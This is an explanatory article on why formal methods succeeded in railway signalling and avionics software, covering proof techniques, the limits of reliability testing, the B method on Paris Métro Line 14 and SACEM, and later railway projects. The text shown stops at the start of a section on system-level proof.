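# What made formal methods succeed in railway signalling and avionics software

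## What does it mean to prove software correct?

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying software and showing that it meets its specification. A specification is an exact statement of what the software must do or must never do. Computer scientists began work on these techniques in the 1960s, and the railway and avionics industries later adopted them for software that lives depend on. Railway suppliers have proved safety software for driverless metros since the 1990s. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that since 2001 a group at Airbus has been moving the techniques from research projects to the teams that write avionics software. Whether formal methods could be applied to AI systems in the same way depends on what made them work in those two industries.

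A train cannot steer around an obstacle and takes a long distance to stop, so its driver often cannot avoid a collision by braking once the obstacle is in view. Signalling therefore keeps trains apart by giving each one permission to run only up to a certain point. The interlocking prevents a signaller from setting up two conflicting routes at once. Automatic train protection continuously compares the train's speed with the permitted speed and applies the emergency brake if the train goes too fast. On a driverless metro, the software also keeps the doors shut unless the train is standing at a platform. If such software cannot confirm that it is safe to proceed, it can nearly always avoid danger by stopping the train.

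Flight control software must keep working for as long as the aircraft is in the air. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends an electrical signal to computers, which combine it with sensor readings such as airspeed to calculate how far to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. They repeat this calculation many times a second.

### A proof about three lines of code

Here is a toy version of the rule that keeps trains apart. The computer runs it repeatedly. The number `gap` is the free track, in whole metres, between a train and the one ahead, and `step` is the proposed distance for the train to travel before the next run.

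```
read step
if step > gap then step := 0
gap := gap - step
```

The specification is that `gap` must never fall below zero, because a negative gap means a collision. This condition, `gap ≥ 0`, is also an invariant, a statement about a program's data that must hold in every state the program reaches.

To prove it, an engineer must show that the invariant holds at the start and that each round preserves it. It holds at the start if the train starts out behind the other one. For each round to preserve it, if `gap ≥ 0` before the three lines run, then `gap ≥ 0` must hold afterwards, whatever `step` is. Formulas like these are called proof obligations. A tool generates them from the program, and a person or a program must prove every one to show that the design is correct. The proof of the second obligation needs only two cases to cover every pair of values of `step` and `gap`. If `step` is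 larger than `gap`, the second line sets `step` to zero and `gap` does not change. Otherwise, the third line subtracts a number no larger than `gap`, so the result cannot be negative.

Suppose a programmer types `gap + 1` instead of `gap` in the second line. The program goes wrong only when the distance requested is exactly one metre more than the distance available. A tester who never tries that combination will miss the error, but the proof will fail at that case. An analysis is sound if it never misses an error of the kind it checks for, given its stated assumptions. Testing is sound only if the tester tries every possible combination of values.

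### Three families of methods

Specialists usually sort formal methods into deductive proof, model checking and abstract interpretation, though *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* (Wiels, Delmas and colleagues, 2012) notes that the distinctions between them have become less clear.

The toy example used deductive proof. For each piece of code, the engineer writes a precondition (what must be true before it runs) and a postcondition (what must be true after). A tool turns the code and conditions into proof obligations for an automatic prover or a person to settle. The method can handle unlimited ranges of values and rich properties. It takes human effort because someone has to write the conditions, and a true invariant is often too weak to be proved on its own. The engineer must then find auxiliary facts to strengthen it, which Wiels and colleagues describe as slow work by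 hand. The B method, which goes from an abstract model to code by proved steps, is a form of deductive proof.

Model checking replaces argument with exhaustive search. The tool explores every behaviour of a formal model and looks for one that violates the property. If it finds one, it gives the engineer a counterexample, which is a concrete run that ends in the bad state. If `gap` runs from 0 to 1,000 and `step` from 0 to 40, the toy program has 41,041 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. But the number of combinations multiplies with each pair of trains added to the model, so ten such pairs have more than 10⁴⁶. Engineers call this growth state explosion, and much of the research on model checking is about ways to avoid it.

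Abstract interpretation computes a safe overestimate of all the states a program can reach. It might keep only a lowest and highest value for each variable. With the same ranges for the toy program, `step` still lies between 0 and 40 after the second line, and `gap` between 0 and 1,000. Subtracting the range of `step` from that of `gap` puts the new `gap` between −40 and 1,000, so the tool warns of a possible collision. This is a false alarm. No real run can produce a collision, because `step` is never larger than `gap`, but the two ranges do not record that fact. A finer analysis that tracked the relation between the two numbers would eliminate the false alarm but need more computation.

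In return, the method is automatic, since nobody has to write preconditions and postconditions. It suits checking for run-time errors, which are operations with undefined or forbidden results, such as division by zero or an array index out of bounds. Astrée, the analyser that Airbus applies to flight control code, works this way.

Engineers also combine methods from different families. In trials on the flight control software of its Falcon business jets, Dassault-Aviation had to prove a few hundred assertions, mostly limits on the range of a value. Moy and Ledinot report that abstract interpretation proved about 85 percent of them and deductive proof the rest.

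### Why testing is not enough

Exhaustive testing would be as good as a proof, but it is impractical for almost any real program. A function with just two 32-bit inputs has about 18 billion billion input pairs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need 585 years to try them all. Most control software also keeps data from one cycle to the next, so its output depends on earlier inputs too.

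The fallback is to estimate statistically how often the software fails by running it under realistic conditions and counting the failures. Whether that is good enough depends on the target failure rate, which is very strict in aviation. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the target comes from aiming for less than one accident in 10 million flying hours from all systems together. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each condition is allowed to occur once in a billion hours.

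How long must a test run to support such a figure? Suppose the software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−λT). To have 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, the tester needs a test so long that software exactly at that limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing it:

e^(−T/10⁹) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ 10⁹ × ln 20 ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours.

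Three billion hours is about 340,000 years of running one machine without a failure or a change to the software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table with the same number from IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety-related electronics. For 99% confidence, the table gives 4.6 billion hours.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made the classic statement of this argument in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They examined whether anything could make the statistical approach work. For a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, they calculated that a tester should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running ten thousand copies side by side would cut that to 114 years, but they noted that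 tests rarely have more than ten because the systems are so expensive.

Butler and Finelli then considered ways to shorten the testing. Running tests faster than real time helps with a system that takes in one input a month, for which 16 days might be enough. Flight control software takes in ten or more inputs a second, a rate the tester can't change. Another shortcut is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six experimental programs and found that waiting for the last necessary bug to appear would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

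Redundancy is an unreliable shortcut because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. In a redundant system, three teams write the program separately and the computers vote on the result. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs in a well-known experiment, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. For a very reliable system, nobody could check whether the failures were independent, because observing the rare joint failures would take as long as the original test.

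This arithmetic assumes a constant chance of failure, runs that do not influence each other, test inputs that match real use, and a reliable way to tell a wrong output from a right one. Daniels and Tudor think software mostly violates these assumptions. A program with a 16-bit counter can run correctly 65,535 times and fail on the next run. One that mishandles 29 February can run for 35,040 hours without failing and then fail the next day. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that such examples break the conditions of the statistical model and so do not count against it. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *Letter to the Editor*, called the date example a textbook sampling mistake. Their objection seems right as a defence of statistics, but where the assumptions fail, a record of failure-free tests is weaker evidence for certifying an aircraft than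 the formula implies.

The two sides agree on the main point. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that nobody can demonstrate ultra-high reliability before a system enters service, and they still hold that view. They accept that some aircraft software seems to have reached it, judging by decades of flight, but that evidence comes only after the software is in service. The argument doesn't apply to modest targets. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England had to fail no more than once in a thousand demands, because there was other protection if it failed. By the formula above, about 3,000 demands without a failure give 95% confidence in that, and engineers eventually demonstrated the target by statistical testing.

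Other evidence can supplement testing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) combines test results with what an assessor already has reason to believe, for example from detailed analysis of the code, and calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with both. That conclusion depends partly on how much the assessor trusts the earlier evidence, and small departures from independence between runs can change it considerably.

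For mistakes in development, EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, interprets "extremely improbable" as a level of confidence in the development process, not a measured failure rate. DO-178C, the standard for airliner software, also doesn't assign failure rates to its software levels. Approval therefore depends on how the developers worked and what they checked, so proof can count towards it.

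### What a proof covers

A proof establishes that a stated property holds in every case under stated assumptions. It guarantees nothing beyond that, so it does not supply the missing reliability figure. Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment can show that formal verification yields ultra-reliable software, so the case for it must rest on extrapolation or reasoning.

The toy program shows how much that leaves out. Its proof assumes that a train refused permission stays where it is, but a real train at speed takes hundreds of metres to stop. It also assumes that the train ahead never rolls back and that the number `gap` matches the actual track. The property is also narrow, since a program that never let any train move would satisfy it.

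Real projects face the same gaps on a larger scale. Moy and Ledinot want engineers to know, understand and justify every assumption, a typical one being the range of values from a sensor. They also point out that formal methods cannot detect all missing requirements. A proof about source code holds for the software running on the aircraft only if the compiler, which translates that code into machine instructions, preserves what the engineers proved.

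Formal verification is tractable only for a system designed to suit it, as Johnson and Butler of NASA argued in *Design for Validation*. Seven features of the railway and avionics projects may explain why proof worked there. But a handful of successes that share a feature cannot show that the feature mattered, and several of these features tend to occur together.

1. Bounded inputs: the software reads a known set of values, each within a known range.
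2. Exact properties: engineers can state in mathematics what must always or never happen.
3. Restricted code: programmers avoid language features that make analysis hard.
4. Stable requirements: the specification changes slowly enough for the proofs to keep up.
5. Specialised tools and trained staff: suitable provers and analysers exist, along with people who can use them.
6. Accepted evidence: the approving authority gives credit for a proof.
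7. Lower cost than testing: over the life of the product, proving is cheaper than the tests it replaces.

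## How was the software of Paris Métro Line 14 proved?

Line 14 of the Paris metro opened in October 1998 as the first fully driverless line of RATP, the city's public transport company. The project was called Météor, short for *Métro Est-Ouest Rapide*. Engineers at the supplier, Matra Transport International, wrote the line's safety software with the B method and proved each step as they went. RATP insisted on proof because of an earlier system, SACEM, whose engineers had written the code first and tried to prove it afterwards.

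### SACEM: proof after the code

In the 1980s, line A of the RER, the regional railway that crosses Paris, was the city's most overloaded line. Three companies led by GEC Alsthom built SACEM, an automatic train protection system, so that trains could run every two minutes instead of every two and a half. This raised capacity by 25% and saved the city from building another line. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston interviewed the engineers in 1992, and their *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (1993) describes SACEM as the first French railway system in which software had a safety-critical role.

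Pierre Chapront of GEC Alsthom worried that there was too much software to test exhaustively. Around 1980 he began reading the research literature and found computer scientist Tony Hoare's method for proving programs from preconditions and postconditions. Verifiers who had taken no part in the design wrote these conditions by hand for each procedure and then proved that the code met them, working upwards from the innermost procedures. The engineers told Craigen and colleagues that the method was very cumbersome but found bugs, some of them dangerous. The proofs covered only the main functions, not the system as a whole.

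If a verifier works out what a procedure should do by reading its code, a mistake in the code can end up in the postcondition, and the proof will succeed anyway. RATP was concerned about this. There were also three sets of proved software by then, and nobody knew whether they were consistent with each other. RATP therefore asked for a second check, in which a team of ten wrote a new formal specification from the top down and compared it with the conditions that the verifiers had built from the bottom up. Jean-Raymond Abrial, the inventor of the B method, was one of the experts involved.

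The comparison found 15 to 20 differences. *B* (Pelhate, 2001), a set of slides by the head of RATP's safety software workshop, reports that it found about 20 design or coding errors and that they delayed the opening by a year. *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) reports that tests on the line had already revealed unsafe behaviour after the official validation, and that proof made it possible to fix bugs the test campaigns had missed. The accounts disagree about the program's size. Craigen and colleagues give 15,000 lines, of which the engineers verified 9,000, while the slides for Bonvoisin's talk, *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017), give more than 60,000.

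This is better evidence than anything from Line 14 for comparing proof with testing, because the same program went through both. The formal work found about 20 errors after the testers had finished. But ten specialists who go through any program again from the beginning will probably find something, so the result may be partly due to the second review rather than the mathematics.

Formal work on SACEM took 120,000 hours, or more than 13 hours for each verified line of code, and did not reduce the testing effort. GEC Alsthom's Laurent Lugand concluded that it could be more efficient to write the specification first and refine it into code during development, which is what Matra did on Line 14.

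### From requirements to a B model

Line 14's control system runs on a computer in each driverless train, one for each section of track, and one for the whole line. The section computer sends each driverless train a target, a point on the track it must not pass, and the train regularly reports its position. Boulanger and Gallardo (2000), in *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*, explain that the designers also had to allow for ordinary trains with drivers on the same track. The computers can control those trains only by setting signals, which the drivers can ignore.

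Engineers first wrote a functional specification of the whole system in ordinary language, divided it among the computers, and turned each part into a list of software requirements, also in ordinary language. Other engineers then restated those requirements in B. In *Formal Methods*, Abrial complained that most industrial requirement documents are either almost nonexistent or far too verbose, so someone has to rewrite them before serious modelling can start.

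Nobody can prove that the restatement is right, because only one of the two versions is written in mathematics. People have to read both and judge whether the two match, but every later step can be proved.

A B model consists of modules called abstract machines. Each has variables, an invariant, and operations that other modules can call. The important invariants come from a safety analysis, in which engineers work out which states could lead to an accident. Dehbonei and Mejia (1994), in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems*, give a simple example from train protection, that the emergency brake is on whenever the speed is greater than the maximum allowed. Their employer, GEC Alsthom, had adopted B for new projects after SACEM.

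Engineers then refine each machine, in one or more steps, until it is close to a program. They can prove each module separately as long as its interface stays the same, which kept the individual proofs small. The Line 14 model had 1,150 components, counting abstract machines, refinements and final versions, averaging about 100 lines each.

The resulting program has a simple structure. It runs in a cycle of 360 milliseconds, during which a train at Line 14's average speed of 40 km/h moves four metres. In each cycle it reads its inputs, calculates and sends its outputs. It has a single task, which nothing can interrupt. That makes proof much easier, because an engineer can reason about one operation at a time, knowing that no other code will run halfway through it. Two tasks of ten steps each that could interrupt one another at any point could run in 184,756 different orders.

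Some of the software did not fit this pattern, and Matra developed it in other ways. Pelhate lists real-time behaviour and the basic system software as outside the method's scope. So the proofs cover what the program calculates in a cycle but not whether it finishes in time.

### One operation, from invariant to array

Railway engineers divide track into blocks, each of which may hold only one train at a time. The following B-style model, much simpler than the real one, describes software that gives trains permission to enter blocks. `BLOCK` is the set of all blocks. The variable `occupied` is the set of blocks that may contain a train, and `authorised` is the set of blocks that some train has permission to enter.

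```
invariant:   occupied ∩ authorised = ∅

initially:   occupied := BLOCK
             authorised := ∅

authorise(b) =
    if b ∉ occupied
    then authorised := authorised ∪ {b}
```

The invariant is that no block is in both the occupied set and the set authorised for entry. At the start, the program marks every block as occupied, because a train could be anywhere, and authorises none, so the invariant holds. The operation `authorise` adds block `b` to the authorised set only if `b` is free.

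To get the proof obligation for `authorise`, the tool takes the invariant and replaces `authorised` with its new value, `authorised ∪ {b}`. It then lists what the prover may assume, which is that the invariant held before and that the test succeeded:

```
assume:   occupied ∩ authorised = ∅
          b ∉ occupied
prove:    occupied ∩ (authorised ∪ {b}) = ∅
```

The set on the last line could contain only blocks that are in both `occupied` and the old `authorised`, and `b` itself. The first assumption rules out the shared blocks and the second rules out `b`, so the set is empty. If the test fails, nothing changes and the invariant still holds. The argument works for any number of blocks and any arrangement of trains.

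If the programmer forgets the test and writes only `authorised := authorised ∪ {b}`, the second assumption disappears from the obligation. The prover can still handle the blocks that were already authorised, but it cannot prove `b ∉ occupied`, which is exactly the missing test. The unproved formula also leads to a counterexample, since calling `authorise(7)` while a train stands in block 7 would put that block in both sets.

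Every other operation must preserve the invariant too. When a sensor detects a train in block `b`, the program must add `b` to `occupied`. Adding `b` alone makes the proof fail, because the train may have had permission to enter and `b` would then be in both sets. The operation must therefore withdraw any permission at the same time. It can't require that the train had permission, because a driver may have passed a stop signal.

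Ordinary programming languages for safety software don't have mathematical sets, so the next step is to refine the sets into something a computer can store. A natural choice is an array with one true-or-false entry for each block. The engineer writes down how the arrays correspond to the sets, for every block `c`:

```
occ(c)  = TRUE   exactly when   c ∈ occupied
auth(c) = TRUE   exactly when   c ∈ authorised
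```

and then writes the new version of the operation:

```
authorise(b) =
    if occ(b) = FALSE
    then auth(b) := TRUE
```

This produces a new proof obligation. If the arrays match the sets before both versions run, they must still match afterwards. The two tests agree, because `occ(b)` is false exactly when `b` is not in `occupied`. After the assignment, `auth(b)` is true and `b` is in the new authorised set, so they match for block `b`. For every other block, neither the array nor the set has changed. This completes the proof. The engineer doesn't have to prove the safety property again, because if no block can be in both sets, and the arrays always match the sets, then no block can have `TRUE` in both arrays. If the programmer had typed `auth(b+1) := TRUE`, the match would have failed at block `b`.

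Refinement can also settle choices that the abstract model left open. Dehbonei and Mejia describe an operation that performs two actions in an unspecified order. A later version picks an order, and the engineer proves that the abstract version allowed the result.

### From B to the running computer

The last version of each module is written in B0, a subset of B containing only constructions that a tool can translate directly into a programming language. Dehbonei and Mejia's translation rules exclude pointers, memory allocation during execution and floating-point numbers. A translator turns the B0 into Ada, a language common in safety-critical work, and a compiler turns the Ada into machine instructions.

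The proof goes only as far as the B0 code, so it doesn't cover faults in the translator, the compiler or the processor. Line 14 guards against these with the Vital Coded Processor, a technique SACEM had used earlier. The program carries a check value with each safety-critical variable and updates it at every instruction. The check value depends on which operations the program has performed, so a tool can calculate the correct value in advance.

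Here is a simplified version of the arithmetic. Each variable has a fixed signature, say 13 for `x` and 29 for `y`, and the computer stores each number as 97 times its value plus its signature. If `x` is 5, it stores 498. If `y` is 7, it stores 708. To calculate `x + y`, the program adds the stored numbers and gets 1,206. Dividing that by 97 leaves a remainder of 42, which is 13 + 29. The remainder would be 42 for any values of `x` and `y`, so the tool can calculate it before the program runs.

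If a compiler error makes the program add `x` to itself, the result is 996 and the remainder is 26. If the program subtracts `y` instead of adding it, the remainder is 81. In either case the remainder isn't 42, so the computer detects an error, though it can't tell what caused it. A hardware fault that left a random number in memory would have about one chance in 97 of giving the right remainder. Real signatures are much longer. *Formally verified source code optimization for safety critical software* (Ouédraogo, Ilik and Straßburger, 2023) puts the chance of missing an error below 2⁻ⁿ for a signature of n bits, which for 32 bits is less than one in four billion.

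Two independently developed translators read the B0 text. In the process that Ouédraogo and colleagues describe at Siemens, which took over Matra's business, one translator's output goes to the Ada compiler and becomes the program, while the other's goes to the tool that calculates the expected signatures. If a single translator fed both, a mistranslated line would change the program and the expected signature in the same way, and the check would pass. With two, a translation error gets through only if both translators make the same mistake or the signatures agree by chance.

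*Vital Software* (Dollé, 2006), written at Siemens, describes this division of labour between proof and processor. Proof deals with errors introduced between the abstract specification and the final B text, and the coded processor deals with errors introduced between that text and the running machine. Neither detects a mistake in the specification. If a check fails, the trains can stop. *RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems* (Chartier, 2007) states that RATP's main safety measure is to stop all trains and switch off the traction power.

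### 27,800 lemmas

Behm, Benoit and colleagues (1999) report in *Météor* that the model had 115,000 lines of B, which produced 86,000 lines of Ada and 27,800 lemmas (the Line 14 papers' term for proof obligations). Some later accounts give 150,000 lines of Ada, but Boulanger and Gallardo explain that this total includes data as well as code.

The automatic prover settled 81% of the lemmas without help, leaving about 5,300. The engineers then customised the tool for the kinds of formula that recurred in their models, which raised the automatic share to 92%. Customising a prover needs care, because a false rule would allow it to prove false lemmas. The remaining 2,254 lemmas needed interactive proof, in which a person guides the tool, for example by splitting a formula into cases or pointing out a useful fact.

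If the automatic prover can't settle a lemma, the lemma may be false, or it may be true but too hard for the prover. Dehbonei and Mejia treat every such lemma as a possible sign of an error. So an engineer has to find out whether the program is wrong, as in the missing-test example, before looking for a proof.

The interactive proofs on Line 14 took 7.1 person-months, according to *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* (Mentré, 2014), a message to a mailing list on system safety. That works out at about 16 lemmas per working day. The total is small for a program of this size, but it leaves out writing the specification and all the refinement, where B projects spend most of their effort. On a later New York project, by Mentré's figures, proof took 9 of 55 person-months.

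Behm and colleagues describe a four-year programme to make the tools fit for industrial use, during which the share of lemmas proved automatically rose from 35% to 80%. At 35%, people would have had to prove about 18,000 of Line 14's lemmas themselves. At the pace they achieved on the project, this would have taken one person almost five years instead of seven months, although many of the extra lemmas would have been easy.

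The programme produced Atelier B, a commercial toolkit. RATP paid for its development together with partners that included the national railway SNCF and GEC Alsthom. The toolkit has a type checker that finds simple mistakes early, a generator that produces the lemmas, an automatic prover, an interactive prover and a translator. GEC Alsthom had been forced to build its own tools after SACEM, and Dehbonei and Mejia concluded from that experience that industrial use of B could not be considered without proper tools.

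Matra gave its developers two weeks of training in B. It also wrote internal handbooks on building and validating B models, set quality thresholds, and assigned validation to a team separate from the developers. The proof work also had to be checked, which Pelhate's diagram of the process shows as a separate step.

### What the tests found

Matra dropped unit tests for the proved software. A unit test runs one procedure on a few chosen inputs, so it could only repeat cases that the lemmas already covered. Tests of how the B modules fit together also became largely unnecessary, because proving the lemmas included proving that each module called the others correctly. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the safety-critical components were not unit tested.

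Engineers still had to test the connections between the B software and the parts that Matra had developed in other ways. They also kept functional tests, which compare the finished software with what the customer wants. Proof cannot replace these tests, because a program may match its B model even when the model is wrong. Finally, they tested the trains on the line.

Behm and colleagues report that no bugs were found in the proved software during Matra's validation, the tests on the line or the first months of operation, the result that made the project famous. An earlier and simpler project had produced several tens of errors at the same stages. CLEARSY, which sells Atelier B, quotes RATP's Claude Hennebert in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) as saying in April 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time".

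RATP's own validation team worked in parallel with Matra and deliberately used other methods. For each safety function, the team listed its properties. One example in Boulanger's slides, *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software*, is that only an equipped train that the system has located and that is running in automatic mode can have a target. The team then built a separate model of the function, used it to choose tests, ran them on the real equipment connected to a simulator, and compared the results with the model's predictions. It ran more than 5,000 tests.

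Boulanger and Gallardo report that this work produced 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and revealed 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, across three versions of three applications. Matra corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the final version.

The 110 anomalies are hard to reconcile with the claim of no bugs. Boulanger and Gallardo don't sort the anomalies by cause or say how many were dangerous. Some may have been in early versions whose proofs were unfinished. Others may have been places where the code correctly followed a B model that was itself wrong, and Matra might not have counted these as software bugs. Together, the two reports support at most the claim that testers found no case in the finished software where the code departed from its proved model. That is still a remarkable result for 86,000 lines, but it doesn't show that the software was free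 of bugs. The 400 criticisms concern the written specifications, which the proofs could not check.

Matra kept the software generic and put facts such as the track layout and train lengths into separate data files. The proofs apply only if the data have certain properties, for instance that neighbouring sections of track link up correctly. RATP therefore built a tool that ran the data generation backwards and compared the result with the original description of the line. Boulanger and Gallardo say that this reversal alone exposed a great many errors.

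It is difficult to say how much of Line 14's success was due to proof. It was one project, and the people who reported that the software had no bugs had also built it. Their comparison with the earlier project is informal, since the two differed in more than the use of B. Matra had been part of the SACEM consortium, so it already had experience with the same kind of problem. The simple cyclic structure of the code would have made testing easier as well as proof. RATP's 400 criticisms may also have led to the correction of mistakes that would otherwise have appeared later as bugs.

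The coded processor can't explain the low bug count, because it detects faults in translation and hardware, not faulty logic. It does matter for the safety record in operation, where it worked alongside the proofs and the tests. The main evidence for proof is that it found errors on SACEM that testing had missed, and that on Line 14, by Matra's count, the tests done after the proof found no bugs.

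## How far did proof spread in railway signalling?

Line 14's original control system was in passenger service from October 1998 to February 2024. Lecomte (2007) reported in *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* that its safety software was still at version 1.0 in 2007, with no bug detected. RATP had extended the line in 2003, apparently without needing a new version, which fits Matra's decision to keep the track layout in separate data files. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020) still reported no bugs since the opening in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*. They work for CLEARSY, the company that sells Atelier B, so their report is weaker evidence than RATP's own fault records would be.

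In June 2024 RATP opened extensions of Line 14 north to Saint-Denis and south to Orly airport. RATP (2024) reports that it completely renewed the automatic control system as part of the same project, and Siemens Mobility's *Renewal and extension of Line 14 in Paris* states that the new system first carried passengers on 26 February. The 25-year record therefore belongs to the old system, although CLEARSY announced when the extensions opened that the software first developed with B "continues to guarantee the safety" of the line. The new system may well contain proved software too, since *B in Large-Scale Projects* (Essamé and Dollé, 2006) explains that Siemens adopted B for all its safety-critical software after Line 14.

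### Larger models, less proof by hand

Siemens next used B on two larger projects, a driverless shuttle at Roissy (Charles de Gaulle) airport and the Canarsie line of the New York subway. Canarsie uses communications-based train control, in which trains report their positions and receive their targets by radio. The line runs day and night and mixes equipped trains with unequipped ones. Its software calculates speed limits continuously, whereas Line 14's software looked them up in precomputed tables.

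The figures below come from Mentré, ter Beek and colleagues and the slides of Dollé (2007), *B in Large-Scale Projects*.

| | Line 14 (1998) | Canarsie (2006) | Roissy (2007) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | about 273,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | more than 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | about 82,500 | 43,610 |
| Proved automatically | 92% | – | 97% |
| Person-months of interactive proof | 7.1 | 9 | 4.6 |

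At Roissy, engineers had to prove about 1,440 obligations themselves, against 2,254 on Line 14. They worked at almost the same pace on both, about 315 a month, so Roissy took less work because the prover left them fewer obligations. If the Canarsie team worked at that pace, the prover must also have proved about 97% of the obligations there.

The share of proof obligations settled automatically has not risen everywhere. Lecomte and colleagues describe a typical on-board controller with 23,000 obligations, 83% of which the prover settled. Engineers gave the prover 3,000 extra mathematical rules, and then had to prove about 450 of them by hand.

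Siemens also automated much of the refinement, which engineers on Line 14 had written by hand. Its tool has about 500 rewriting rules, each of which replaces a pattern in the abstract model with something closer to code. In the block example from Line 14, a rule could turn `authorised := authorised ∪ {b}` into `auth(b) := TRUE` wherever an array represents the set. Dollé explains that this works because the specifications already define how to calculate each new value, and because fewer than ten ways of representing data are enough. A bad rule would make one of the proof obligations for the tool's output fail, so nobody has to trust the rules.

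Suppliers save more work by reusing a whole model. Siemens and Alstom each maintain a product and adapt it for new metros. According to Lecomte and colleagues, Alstom's Urbalis 400 was running on more than 100 metros by 2020, with 1,250 km of line and a quarter of the market for this kind of train control. Siemens Mobility (2025) announced a contract in August to equip Line 13 in Paris with the product that already runs Lines 1, 4 and 14.

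The proofs can be reused because they hold for any track layout that satisfies their assumptions. Someone has to check those assumptions for every new line, and again whenever the track changes.

### Checking the track data

The proofs for the San Juan metro in Puerto Rico relied on about 300 assumptions about the data. Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues describe one of them in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*. Every switch, the movable rails that send a train one way or the other, must have exactly one default position, coded as 0, 1 or 2. In one section of track with switches numbered 0 to 10, switches 3 and 7 have code 1 and the rest have code 0, so the assumption holds. Data that omitted switch 5 would violate it.

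Siemens first tried to prove such statements with Atelier B. The prover copies parts of a formula as it works, so it ran out of memory on tables with thousands of entries. It could not handle 80 of the San Juan assumptions, so engineers spent about a month checking those by hand, partly with huge spreadsheets on paper.

ProB, a tool from the University of Düsseldorf, checks formulas by calculation instead. Once the data are in place, each formula is either true or false, but the tool has to avoid trying too many values to find out which. One rule for Paris Line 1 applied to every whole number between two limits, which depended on a second variable with 123 possible values. Trying every 32-bit number for each of those values would mean checking about 530 billion cases, so ProB works out the limits first and tries only the numbers between them.

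Siemens gave the Düsseldorf team the San Juan files without mentioning that they contained errors. ProB reported four false formulas. The team at first suspected a bug in ProB, but Siemens had already found the same four by hand. The check took 17 minutes, and later versions of ProB took less than one minute. On Line 1, ProB found 12 false statements among 2,024. On São Paulo's Line 4, it found errors that Siemens's existing checks had missed.

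The rules still take work to write and check. Lecomte and colleagues describe projects with 100,000 items of data and 1,000 rules, where checking the data by hand took more than six months. The tool takes minutes, but that doesn't include the time to write the rules, some of which are ten pages long. Independent engineers read and test every rule, because a wrong rule can let wrong data through.

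In December 2019, a high-speed train from Paris to Rennes crossed a switch at 165 km/h where the limit was 100, because the signalling system displayed a limit of 170. Ter Beek and colleagues report that investigators traced this to a data error that nobody had caught during verification. The line used the European Train Control System (ETCS), the standard system for European main lines. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) applies the same technique to ETCS, checking trackside data against rules taken from the ETCS specifications. Ter Beek and colleagues, one of whom works at CLEARSY, say that data validation with B is standard practice on metros, main lines and high-speed lines worldwide.

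### Searching for conflicting routes

When RATP began replacing its old relay interlockings in 2001, it tried modelling their principles in B and judged the approach not fully adequate. Bonvoisin says this was because the language was too far from what signalling engineers knew and because no supplier built interlockings with B. RATP chose model checking instead.

Cimatti, Griggio and Redondi (2024), in *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic*, compare an interlocking to a very elaborate mutual exclusion protocol, a program that stops two users from taking the same resource at once, in this case a piece of track. To verify an interlocking, engineers start with a general rule, for example that two routes sharing a section of track are never set together. They add a description of the station and a model of its interlocking, and a tool combines the three into one problem.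 *Why does it fail?* (2026) works through a small case with eight routes. In industrial tools, signalling engineers supply the track layouts and route tables they already use, and software generates the formulas.

State explosion limited early model checkers to small stations. Modern tools avoid having to visit every state by asking a solver two questions about some small number of steps, k:

- Starting from the initial state, can the system break the rule in any of its first k states?
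- Can k safe states in a row ever lead to an unsafe one?

If both answers are no, the rule always holds, because the first k states are safe and any state that follows k safe states is also safe. A yes to the second question may be a false alarm, because the real system may never reach those k states. The engineer can then try a larger k or add an invariant that excludes them. Tools also ignore parts of the station that cannot affect the rule.

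RATP first tried this on Line 3bis in 2009, alongside ordinary testing, and then used it on Lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. It has also reached main lines. Ter Beek and colleagues list projects for the infrastructure managers of Britain, Norway and Sweden. They also list one at the French railway SNCF that began in 2023 and is still running in 2026. The SNCF project covers new interlockings from Hitachi and Thales.

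Each result applies to only one station, so engineers must repeat the check for the next one. RFI, which manages the Italian network, is developing its own framework for designing interlockings, and Cimatti and colleagues are investigating how to prove the generic logic for all stations at once.

RATP has also applied similar tools to train control software that suppliers did not write in B. Since 2010 it has translated their finished code or design models into a formal model and checked safety requirements on it. Proving code after it was written had caused much trouble on SACEM, but the safety requirements now come from outside the code and a solver does most of the proving. RATP can rerun the whole check automatically when the supplier changes something, and Bonvoisin reports that it has revealed unsafe scenarios nobody expected.

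### Proving that the whole system is safe

System-level proof covers the brakes, sensors and drivers as well as the software, and states why the railway as a whole is safe.

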